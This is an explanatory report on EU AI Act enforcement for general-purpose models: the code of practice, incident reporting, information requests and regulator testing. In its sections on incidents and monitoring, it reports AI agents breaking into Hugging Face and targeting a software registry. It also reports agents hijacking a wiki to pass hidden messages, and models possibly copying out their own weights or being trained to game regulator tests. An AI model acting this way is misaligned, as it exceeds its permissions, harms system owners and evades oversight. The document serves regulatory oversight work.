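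Safeguards come in two kinds. Safety measures, such as filtering training data or releasing a model first to vetted users, limit what the model will do, and must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Security measures protect the weights from theft. At a minimum, the company must prepare for insiders and for outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum does not cover a foreign intelligence service, but the company must also prepare for any other attackers it expects. The security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

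### The model report

The company puts the results in a model report for the AI Office. It justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and says what would make that conclusion wrong. It supplies all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so officials can see how the model behaved. It also includes any available reports from independent evaluators, or explains why it used none, and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the following six months.

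The report is due by the day of release. The company in the example would have to deliver it by 1 June. It could take up to 15 more business days if it supplied a shorter interim report at once and the AI Office accepted that it was acting in good faith. The chapter does not require the company to wait for a reply or get the regulator's permission before release. The company may black out passages only on the basis of national security law in its home country.

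A company must update the report if something undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company changes the model, it must finish the update before putting the new version on the market. It must also send a new report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable successor is less than a month away.

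Outsiders get less information. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out commercially sensitive details. But it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and usually to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

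### Reporting serious incidents

After release, the company has to look out for serious incidents by methods such as monitoring online forums, reading police and media reports, and giving users and downstream providers a way to report problems. The deadline for the first report runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it:

| Consequence | First report to the AI Office within |
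|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

In its first report, the company states what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how it is responding. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must send a final report that analyses the cause of the incident and the outputs that contributed to it. The Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

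The cybersecurity row goes further than the AI Act. Under the code, the theft of a model is reportable even if it has not yet caused any harm of the kinds in the other rows, which the Act's general definition of a serious incident requires.

### Who signed

The Commission currently lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed any of it, and no Chinese developer is on the list, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone in Europe can download.

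The list of signatories used to be longer. Euronews (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, and an earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight of those 28 are no longer listed, all of them little-known firms such as Accexible and Lawise rather than leading developers. One firm, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes.

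Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. Euronews quoted him as saying that it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The rule on stolen weights gives the second objection some support, but the objection has limited force because a company can decline the code and comply with the Act by other means. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta accepted a separate code on labelling AI-generated content in the summer of 2026, so the company does not object to codes in general. About 190 organisations signed the labelling code.

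xAI made a narrower objection. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company's statement that it "supports AI safety". It turned down the transparency and copyright chapters because it considered them harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). The company therefore uses the code for the duties in Article 55 and has to find its own way of showing that it meets those in Article 53.

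### What a signature does in law

The code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate, meaning they consider it to cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Since then, providers have been able to rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A company that leaves out a chapter cannot rely on the code for the duties that chapter covers.

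Following the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that Europe's standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Under the Act, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Suppose the Commission suspects that a company's tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks were too easy. If the company had followed a harmonised standard on such tests, it would be presumed to have complied, and the Commission would have to rebut that presumption. A signatory of the code can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission may still conclude that the tests fell short of Article 55. Samwald and colleagues write in the safety chapter that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

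Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, states that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Commentators have sometimes suggested otherwise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that following the code would bring a presumption of conformity.

The same law removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure on which representatives of the member states vote, and so give it "general validity" in the EU. According to the recital, approval isn't strictly necessary for documents with so little legal effect, and providers can rely on a code once it has passed the assessment of adequacy. (The recital refers to Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for Article 55(2).) The amendment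 also transferred that assessment from the AI Office and the Board to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publish the result.

If the Commission finds a code inadequate, Article 56 also allows it to adopt common rules for meeting the duties, again by implementing act. These rules would apply to every provider, whether or not it had signed the code.

The European Commission has promised signatories that it will focus on whether they adhere to the code. It also said it would assume good faith if a company had not fulfilled every commitment immediately after signing, and that the AI Office would help the company catch up. A company's commitments under the code can also affect the size of a fine.

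### Complying without the code

A company that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act. It must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them, and report to the AI Office the measures it has taken. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code and explains how its measures satisfy the law. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, since the Office will know less about how the company works.

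Non-signatories are still measured against the code. Meta could choose different tests or organise its risk management differently. But if it had no deadline for reporting an incident, or no written criteria for an acceptable risk, it would have to persuade the AI Office that it had an equally good alternative. Christoph expects the difference in treatment to give companies a tangible reason to sign, provided the Office visibly applies it.

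### Enforcement aid or self-regulation

The code makes the AI Office's work easier wherever it replaces a general duty with a specific deadline or a required document. Officials can check whether a report arrived within five days and contained the sample outputs, instead of arguing with each company over how soon "without undue delay" is or what evidence a proper risk assessment should produce. But the code leaves companies to decide, for the most part, how much risk is acceptable.

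A signatory defines its own risk levels, chooses its own safety margin and judges whether its model is within them. It has to justify these choices to the AI Office, but the code sets no common limit. Two companies could report the same test result to officials and reach opposite conclusions about release, each following its own framework. This flexibility is reasonable because nobody knows how to state a defensible limit for risks such as loss of control, but it also lets a company meet its commitments by making them undemanding.

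The code's definitions also tie its standard to the industry. It defines "best practice" as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at the time. "State of the art" means the research and technology beyond that, and model evaluations have to reach this higher level. Many other measures need only be "appropriate", a requirement that best practice can satisfy. These definitions put pressure on a company that lags behind its competitors, but little if all of them are equally lax. The signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with model safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

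Outside critics worry most about verification. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to enforce the code fully rather than abandon it, and to build the capacity to check companies' figures for compute and test results. The chairs of the safety chapter had made similar requests when they published it, including 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and a reporting channel for whistleblowers.

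These criticisms are fair, but they would apply more strongly without the code. Article 55 already requires providers to evaluate their own models, and a company outside the code also has to report on itself, with fewer fixed criteria to check it against. Because the code carries no presumption of conformity, the Commission can still reject a framework whose limits are too generous. If it never does, the limits companies set for themselves will in effect become the legal limits.

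The AI Office plans to review the text at least every two years, with the first review no later than the summer of 2027. It will then invite the signatories to sign the updated version, and each can decline.

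## Monitoring providers and requesting information

Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the law and adhere to approved codes of practice. The Office can start monitoring without a complaint or suspicion. Officials can read what companies publish, follow the news and ask questions. But most of what happens inside an AI company never becomes public, so they also depend on reports from people such as the company's staff or business customers. If these sources leave gaps, the Commission can send the provider a formal request for information under Article 91. It first did so in August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

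### How a concern reaches the AI Office

The main routes differ in who may use them and in what the Office has to do afterwards:

| Route | Who may use it | What it must contain | What the Office must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Model providers | No set content | No set step |
| Serious-incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | Relevant information about the incident and possible remedies | No set step |
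| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | The model provider's contact point, the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for alleging a breach | Hear the complainant before closing any proceedings that began with the complaint |
| Public complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Name and contact details, the country of the incident and a detailed description | Take the complaint into account when supervising AI systems |
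| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider | An account of the suspected breach; a name is optional | Keep the report confidential |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | The provider's contact point, the facts and the panel's reasons | Inform the AI Board before using formal powers to look into the alert |

None of these obliges the Office to open an investigation. A complainant who believes officials mishandled a case can go to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions but cannot order the Commission to act against a company.

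### Talks with providers

The Office uses technical compliance dialogues to press companies to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission expects to hold more of these dialogues now that it has formal powers. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary, so the dialogues are not entirely optional.

The Office learned more from some companies than from others in the first year. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The information they held back included the compulsory training summary. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents model providers, calls the Office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways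 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Incident reports

The code of practice sets deadlines for incident reports and specifies their contents, and the Commission has begun to comment on their quality. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

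The Office receives a report only if the provider notices the incident and judges it serious. In July 2026, OpenAI told the Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It filed no report about its agents targeting RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers made that incident public in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that the company may read its reporting duty narrowly, and notes that the Act isn't clear about how serious an incident has to be.

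Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a report on the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. Euractiv counts the incident among those OpenAI did not report, but a named spokesperson's confirmation is better evidence. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay" or only after the story was out.

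Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers incidents during testing before release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the break-in at Hugging Face probably fell outside the duty. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

### Complaints from companies that use a model

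Article 89 gives downstream providers a right to complain about the company whose model they use. For example, if an airline asks the developer of the model behind its customer-service assistant what the model cannot do reliably, and gets no useful answer, the developer may be breaching its duty under Article 53 to inform downstream providers.

The airline can fill in the template from the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), sign it and email it in any official EU language. The complaint must explain why the airline counts as a downstream provider and give enough detail for officials to assess the alleged breach. The Office assigns it a reference number and promises to tell the airline if the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit, but there is no deadline for the assessment.

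Complaining also carries a commercial risk. The airline has to give its name, and the Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing the case, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The company under investigation can also get access to the file to defend itself. A small firm that depends on one developer's model may therefore put up with poor documentation, and PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies complain.

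The procedural rules reduce the risk a little, though they protect the airline's trade secrets better than its relationship with its supplier. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the accused company can see documents only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, and only with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions but may not share the contents with their client.

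### Complaints from the public

Anyone can use the public complaint tool, but it covers only AI systems that the Office itself supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. The Office can pass a complaint to a national authority only if the complainant has agreed beforehand.

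These limits leave out some of the people with most reason to complain about a model. A novelist who thinks a developer has no proper copyright policy cannot use the public tool, and she can use the downstream channel only if she builds AI systems. PPC Land expects publishers to take an interest in the downstream channel, but they too would have to build AI systems to use it. Similarly, a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into could complain about the agent as a product, if the developer offers that product in the EU, but not about the developer's failure to assess the model's risks or report the incident.

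Any of them can still write to the AI Office, which can use its general monitoring power to follow up on what they report. But they have no right to a hearing before the Commission drops the matter.

### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower tool is older than the two complaint channels. The Commission launched it at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), four months after the chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for something like it. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. They can attach documents, and they can submit reports and answer officials' follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. Unlike the public complaint tool, it accepts reports about the duties of model providers.

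Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by their employers. This protection matters because staff are most likely to know about a problem that their company has decided not to disclose. However, the directive operates through member states' national laws, and most of the leading developers are American. An engineer in San Francisco who reports a breach to the EU probably has to rely more on anonymity than on the directive.

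### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the scientific panel may issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as posing systemic risk. The panel can therefore warn about a new danger from a model that the Commission has already classified, as well as about a model that it has not classified. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use any of its formal powers over models to look into the alert, including the power to request information.

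The panel may need information from a company to judge whether a risk is real, but it has no power to demand it. It must ask the Commission to request the information on its behalf and explain why. The Office must then assess whether to issue the request, under a rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*. Under Article 91, the request must be proportionate and the panel must need the information for its tasks.

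### A request for information, step by step

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it has to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether it complies. This additional information can include emails about a decision to release a model, contracts with outside testers, or answers that the company has to write specially. The Commission can make a request without opening proceedings, so it can put the same questions to many companies without accusing any of them.

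The Office may begin with a structured dialogue, but the provider cannot insist on one. This can help officials find out which documents exist before they ask for them. The invitation has a legal effect, although the discussion may seem much like a technical compliance dialogue to participants. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and an invitation to a structured dialogue about that breach restarts this period, as does a request for information.

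For example, if a breach ended on 1 September 2026, the Commission would have until 1 September 2031. If it sent a request about that breach on 1 March 2028, the deadline would move to 1 March 2033. Further steps could extend the deadline again, but only to 1 September 2036, plus any time a court case takes up.

Next comes the letter. It must state:

- the legal basis and purpose of the request;
- the information that the Commission wants;
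- the period for supplying it;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The statement of purpose lets the provider argue that a question is unrelated to compliance. The Act sets no standard deadline for the reply, so the Commission chooses one in each case. It may extend the deadline if the provider asks before it passes and gives good reasons, but it must weigh those reasons against any harm the delay would do to its investigation.

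The reply must be digital and carry a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. A file that is unreadable or contains malware counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The implementing regulation also provides for companies to share information in real or near real time through a software interface, so the Commission could in principle receive a continuous feed of data.

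The provider must answer through the people who can legally act for it or through its representative. Providers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative before they place a model on the market. A lawyer may also reply for a provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for the reply. For example, if a law firm submits an out-of-date test report and leaves out later, worse results, the provider is responsible for the misleading reply.

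### Whether a provider may decline a "simple request"

According to Mätzler, the first letters were titled "Simple request for information", although their contents were less simple. The title suggests that a reply is voluntary, because of how other EU laws use the term "simple request". Under competition law and the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by formal decision. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, and risks a fine only if it replies with wrong or misleading information. The Commission has to adopt a decision to compel a reply.

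Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, and the provider must supply the information. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request as well as for giving false answers. The implementing regulation of July 2026 also doesn't mention simple requests. A provider therefore may not decline a request, regardless of how it is labelled.

Article 91 does resemble the older model in one respect. The Commission's letter must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it need not warn of a fine for failing to reply. A company that ignored its first letter could complain that the Commission had not warned it of that fine. This would be a weak defence, since the duty to reply and the fine are both in the Act, but it gives the Commission a reason to be cautious.

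In practice, the Commission seems to proceed in two stages. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the company faces a fine if it still does not respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Article 91 does not require the second request. Officials most likely took the title from their work under the other laws, along with the habit of asking once before threatening a fine.

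### The first round of requests

The Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide but did not name them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes remarks by Regnier from the news agency Agence Europe, in which he described two tracks, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency.

On safety, the Commission wrote to some developers of the most advanced models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know:

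- how they protect their models and the physical infrastructure against theft, whether by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The first question is about the duty in Article 55 to protect a model against cyberattack, and the others relate to how a company evaluates its models and tracks incidents. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their obligations under Article 55.

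The Commission used the copyright track to follow up with companies that had either not published their training summary, which was a publicly visible breach, or not replied to informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had previously reported that many developers gave only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* gives the figure of 30 for the requests as a whole, but Euractiv gives it for copyright alone. Both could be right if the developers asked about safety also received the copyright questions. Mätzler describes the Article 55 questions as an addition to a general request, which fits that reading.

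Not every developer of an advanced model received the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Office had been in close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to firms that had no informal contact with the Office. A company could evidently avoid a formal letter, at least for a while, by voluntarily talking to officials. But in October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the agent incidents because the Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

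Mätzler also infers from the letters that officials now expect a provider to have already checked whether its model is general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, drafted its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

### When the first letters went out

Mätzler, a lawyer, dates the first requests to Monday 24 August 2026, while press reports put them on either 29 August or 1 September. Commissioner Virkkunen said in an interview Euractiv published on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The first letters therefore almost certainly went out between 24 and 26 August, which fits Mätzler's date but not the later ones.

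The news became widely known on 1 September. At that day's midday press briefing, the Commission confirmed that requests were already under way, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). General news sites had the story by the afternoon, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission never said that it sent all the letters at once, so some may have reached companies around Saturday 29 August, three days after the interview appeared, but those were not the first.

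### What documents can reveal

Reviewing documents works best where a company's duty is to produce a document. Officials can see at once that a company has no copyright policy, or that its safety framework lacks a section the code requires. They can also look for contradictions. For example, a company might tell the Office that it gives outside evaluators generous access, but cite no outside evaluation in its model report and write there that no suitable evaluator was available.

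A regulator can also judge a company's practices much more easily if it asks many companies the same questions, because the Act describes most of the safety duties in general terms. If nine developers monitor their agents' traffic around the clock and the tenth checks a sample once a week, the tenth will find it hard to argue that its practice is appropriate.

A document contains only what somebody at the company knew and wrote down. A test report can be accurate and still understate what a model can do, for example because the testers gave the model too little time or poor tools. A company also cannot hand over records of an incident it never noticed. The threat of a fine for misleading answers makes lying riskier, but it does not help when the company itself doesn't know the answer. To punish a false answer, the Commission must first detect it, which requires evidence from elsewhere, such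 as a former employee's testimony or the Commission's own tests.

The agent incidents of 2026 made this dependence a political issue. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who leads its work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). But senior Commission officials told reporters on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before these became public (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). The companies were still sending further information, and the officials were considering whether to follow up more formally.

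Benifei's complaint does hold for the Parliament and the public, who had no access to those private reports. The officials' answer does not rebut his larger point, since the Commission too had heard about the incidents from the companies responsible. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, but almost everything else that outsiders knew came from OpenAI, according to the European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that in September, after the takeover of the wiki became known, Benifei urged the Office to obtain access to models and test them independently "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting".

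The safety-track questions suggest that the Office knows its weaknesses. An outside evaluator with good access may find what the company's own testers missed, and a developer that monitors its agents closely has more incidents to report. Officials can ask about outside evaluation and monitoring to learn how far to trust a company's other answers. However, they must take the replies to these questions largely on trust too until they examine the models themselves.

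## Access to models and testing by the regulator

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can check a company's written answers by testing its model, and the European Commission can demand the access needed for the tests. The Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under these rules.

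### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The text in the European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model classified as posing systemic risk.

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but the Office has to request information first and can test a model only if that information is insufficient. The Act does not define "insufficient". Because the purpose of testing is to assess compliance, information is insufficient if officials still cannot judge whether the provider complies, even if the provider has answered every question and argues that they therefore have no reason to test.

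The Office can evaluate a model on the systemic-risk ground without an earlier request or a suspected breach, so a company that has followed every rule may still have to give testers access to its model. Article 92 mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for such an evaluation, but the Office can also act without one.

On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. The Board cannot veto an evaluation, and Article 92 sets no form or deadline for the consultation. The Board has met about every three months, and Uuk reports that the next meeting is due in early March 2027. Waiting for a meeting could delay an urgent test by months, but Article 92 does not rule out consulting the members in writing instead.

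It is less certain whether the power covers models that a company keeps out of the EU. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considers it unclear whether the Act covers a model that nobody in the EU can use but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems. The provider could also invoke the Act's exemption for pre-release research and testing.

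### The access decision

Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risks. For example, if officials learn that the provider keeps a version of the model that does not refuse requests for its own testers to use, they can ask for that version.

The Commission then adopts a formal decision. Between them, Article 92 and Article 2 of the implementing regulation require it to specify:

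- the legal basis, purpose and reasons;
- the technical means, tools and components through which the provider must give access;
- the conditions, including the deadline;
- the fines for failing to give access.

Unlike a first request for information, an access decision warns the company that ignoring it can lead to a fine.

The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work it handles in a given time). Without them, a company could technically comply by offering a connection so slow that a test with thousands of steps would take months. The regulation forbids any constraint, technical or otherwise, that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

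### Levels of access

Article 2 lists several kinds of access without explaining them. Testers might use them as follows:

| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Giving the model tasks and reading its responses, as a business customer does |
| Internal access | Using versions and tools that only staff have, such as a version without refusals |
| Source code | Checking how the software around the model filters requests |
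| Weights | Running a copy and retraining it to see how easily the safeguards come off |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examining how well the company protects the model against theft |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Observing the model's internal calculations as it works, and changing them to see the effect |

The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It can include all the access the provider's employees have, and under the regulation it is "not limited to" that.

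The reference to employees was already in the draft of March 2026. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that it set "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", according to PPC Land (2026). Under a rule based purely on staff access, a company that kept its weights from nearly all its engineers might have to give the regulator less access than a competitor that shared them more widely. The final wording avoids this problem by letting the Commission ask for more access than employees have. This widens the Commission's power, whereas the association had wanted to limit access to what was "necessary and proportionate".

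AI & Partners also complained that companies had no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The final regulation does not provide one. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision requiring access, but a lawsuit does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it. In the meantime, the company must normally give access or risk a fine.

### Switching off the logs

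AI companies routinely log users' prompts and their models' responses. When the Commission tests a model, it can require the provider to disable any logging that could track the tests, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. The draft would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" such logging, but the final text only covers disabling it.

If a company logs the regulator's tests, it could read the questions and learn what the regulator suspects. It could also train the model on those questions before the next round, so that the model does well on the test without becoming safer. But companies also use these logs to detect misuse and theft, so if logging were turned off, a company might not notice an intruder who had taken over a tester's account.

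The Commission would also have trouble checking that logging was off. As long as the model runs on the company's computers, officials largely have to trust that the company followed the order. They could avoid this by running a copy of the model on their own machines, but they would then be responsible for protecting the weights.

### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Article 4 of the regulation provides three ways to find them. The Commission can:

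- publish a call for expressions of interest, and keep a standing list of suitable candidates for later evaluations;
- appoint members of the scientific panel directly;
- buy the service through a public procurement procedure.

Using the panel is quickest, since the Commission has already vetted its members. The European Commission (2025) invited applications from people with expertise to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI. However, panel members could end up testing a model about which they had issued a qualified alert. Article 3, which covers experts' independence, does not address this.

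Experts must be independent of every provider, not just the one whose model they test. The Commission has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether they have evaluated models for the Commission before. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

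A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, because the regulation only requires the Commission to take it into account. The field is small, and the people who know how to test advanced models often do so for the developers. A strict ban might therefore leave the Commission with few qualified candidates, but a lenient approach would let a company's own contractors check its work.

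A provider can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the expert lacks the required qualities. The regulation sets no deadline for objecting and does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert lacks those qualities. (The clause on ending appointments cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, apparently by mistake.) The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

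### An illustration: testing for help with cyberattacks

In a hypothetical case, a company has released a model with systemic risk. It reports to the AI Office that the model cannot break into a well-defended business network, because it failed in all 20 of the company's tests. When the Office asks how the company ran the tests, the company answers honestly and completely that each attempt lasted half an hour and that the testers used the public version, which refuses many hacking tasks. Officials still cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or only refused or ran out of time.

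The Office consults the AI Board and then holds a structured dialogue with the company, which mentions that its safety team has a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The Commission adopts a decision giving the company 14 days to provide both versions through an API, with capacity for 50 simultaneous sessions. The company must stop recording the testers' prompts and the model's responses, but it may still measure the testers' use of computing power. The Commission does not ask for the weights, because the test can be done without them.

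On the tenth day, the company asks for another week to set up an account without logging. The Commission agrees, since the delay would not harm its investigation.

The Commission now needs testers. It rejects one cybersecurity firm because that firm had a contract with the company eight months ago. It appoints another firm, which last worked for an AI developer three years ago. The company objects because that developer is a rival, but the Commission keeps the firm because such an old contract does not clearly prove a lack of independence.

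The testers build an offline replica of a business network. The model starts with one employee's stolen password and has to reach the customer database. The testers give each version of the model 50 attempts of up to ten hours. The version without refusals succeeds in 18 attempts (36%). The public version succeeds in four (8%), after the testers disguise the attack as routine maintenance.

The Office finds that the model has the ability the company ruled out in its report, and that the safeguards stop most but not all attacks in the test. It still has to consider how far results from one simulated network apply to real ones.

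Articles 2 to 4 do not require the Commission to write a report or show the provider its results. The Office might just discuss the results with the provider and ask for stronger safeguards. To fine the provider for inadequate testing, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings, give it access to the evidence behind them and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, up from at least 14 in the draft.

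### What testing capacity the Office has

The Office began buying outside help more than a year before it could compel access. The EU AI Act Newsletter put the value of its tender at €9.08 million. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots:

| Lot | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
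| 2 | Cyber offence |
| 3 | Loss of control |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents |

The first four subjects are the four risks that signatories of the code of practice must always assess, and the fifth is not among them.

In the five risk areas, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how harm could occur and what level of risk should cause concern. They adapt public tests and build new ones that only the Commission can see, which makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. On request, they do more complex work such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The scope varies by lot.

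FAR.AI (2026), a non-profit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would lead the first lot for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The consortium also has three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to make models misbehave. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

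The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks in a project that runs until the end of 2028, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis is developing tools to check companies against the code of practice, which it also helped the Office prepare. This would not count as a conflict of interest under Article 3, which mainly concerns ties to providers.

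The budget is small for the work. Spread evenly over six lots and three years, €9.08 million comes to about €500,000 per lot per year. That would pay for a few specialists and some computing time, but an uplift study with many participants could use up much of it.

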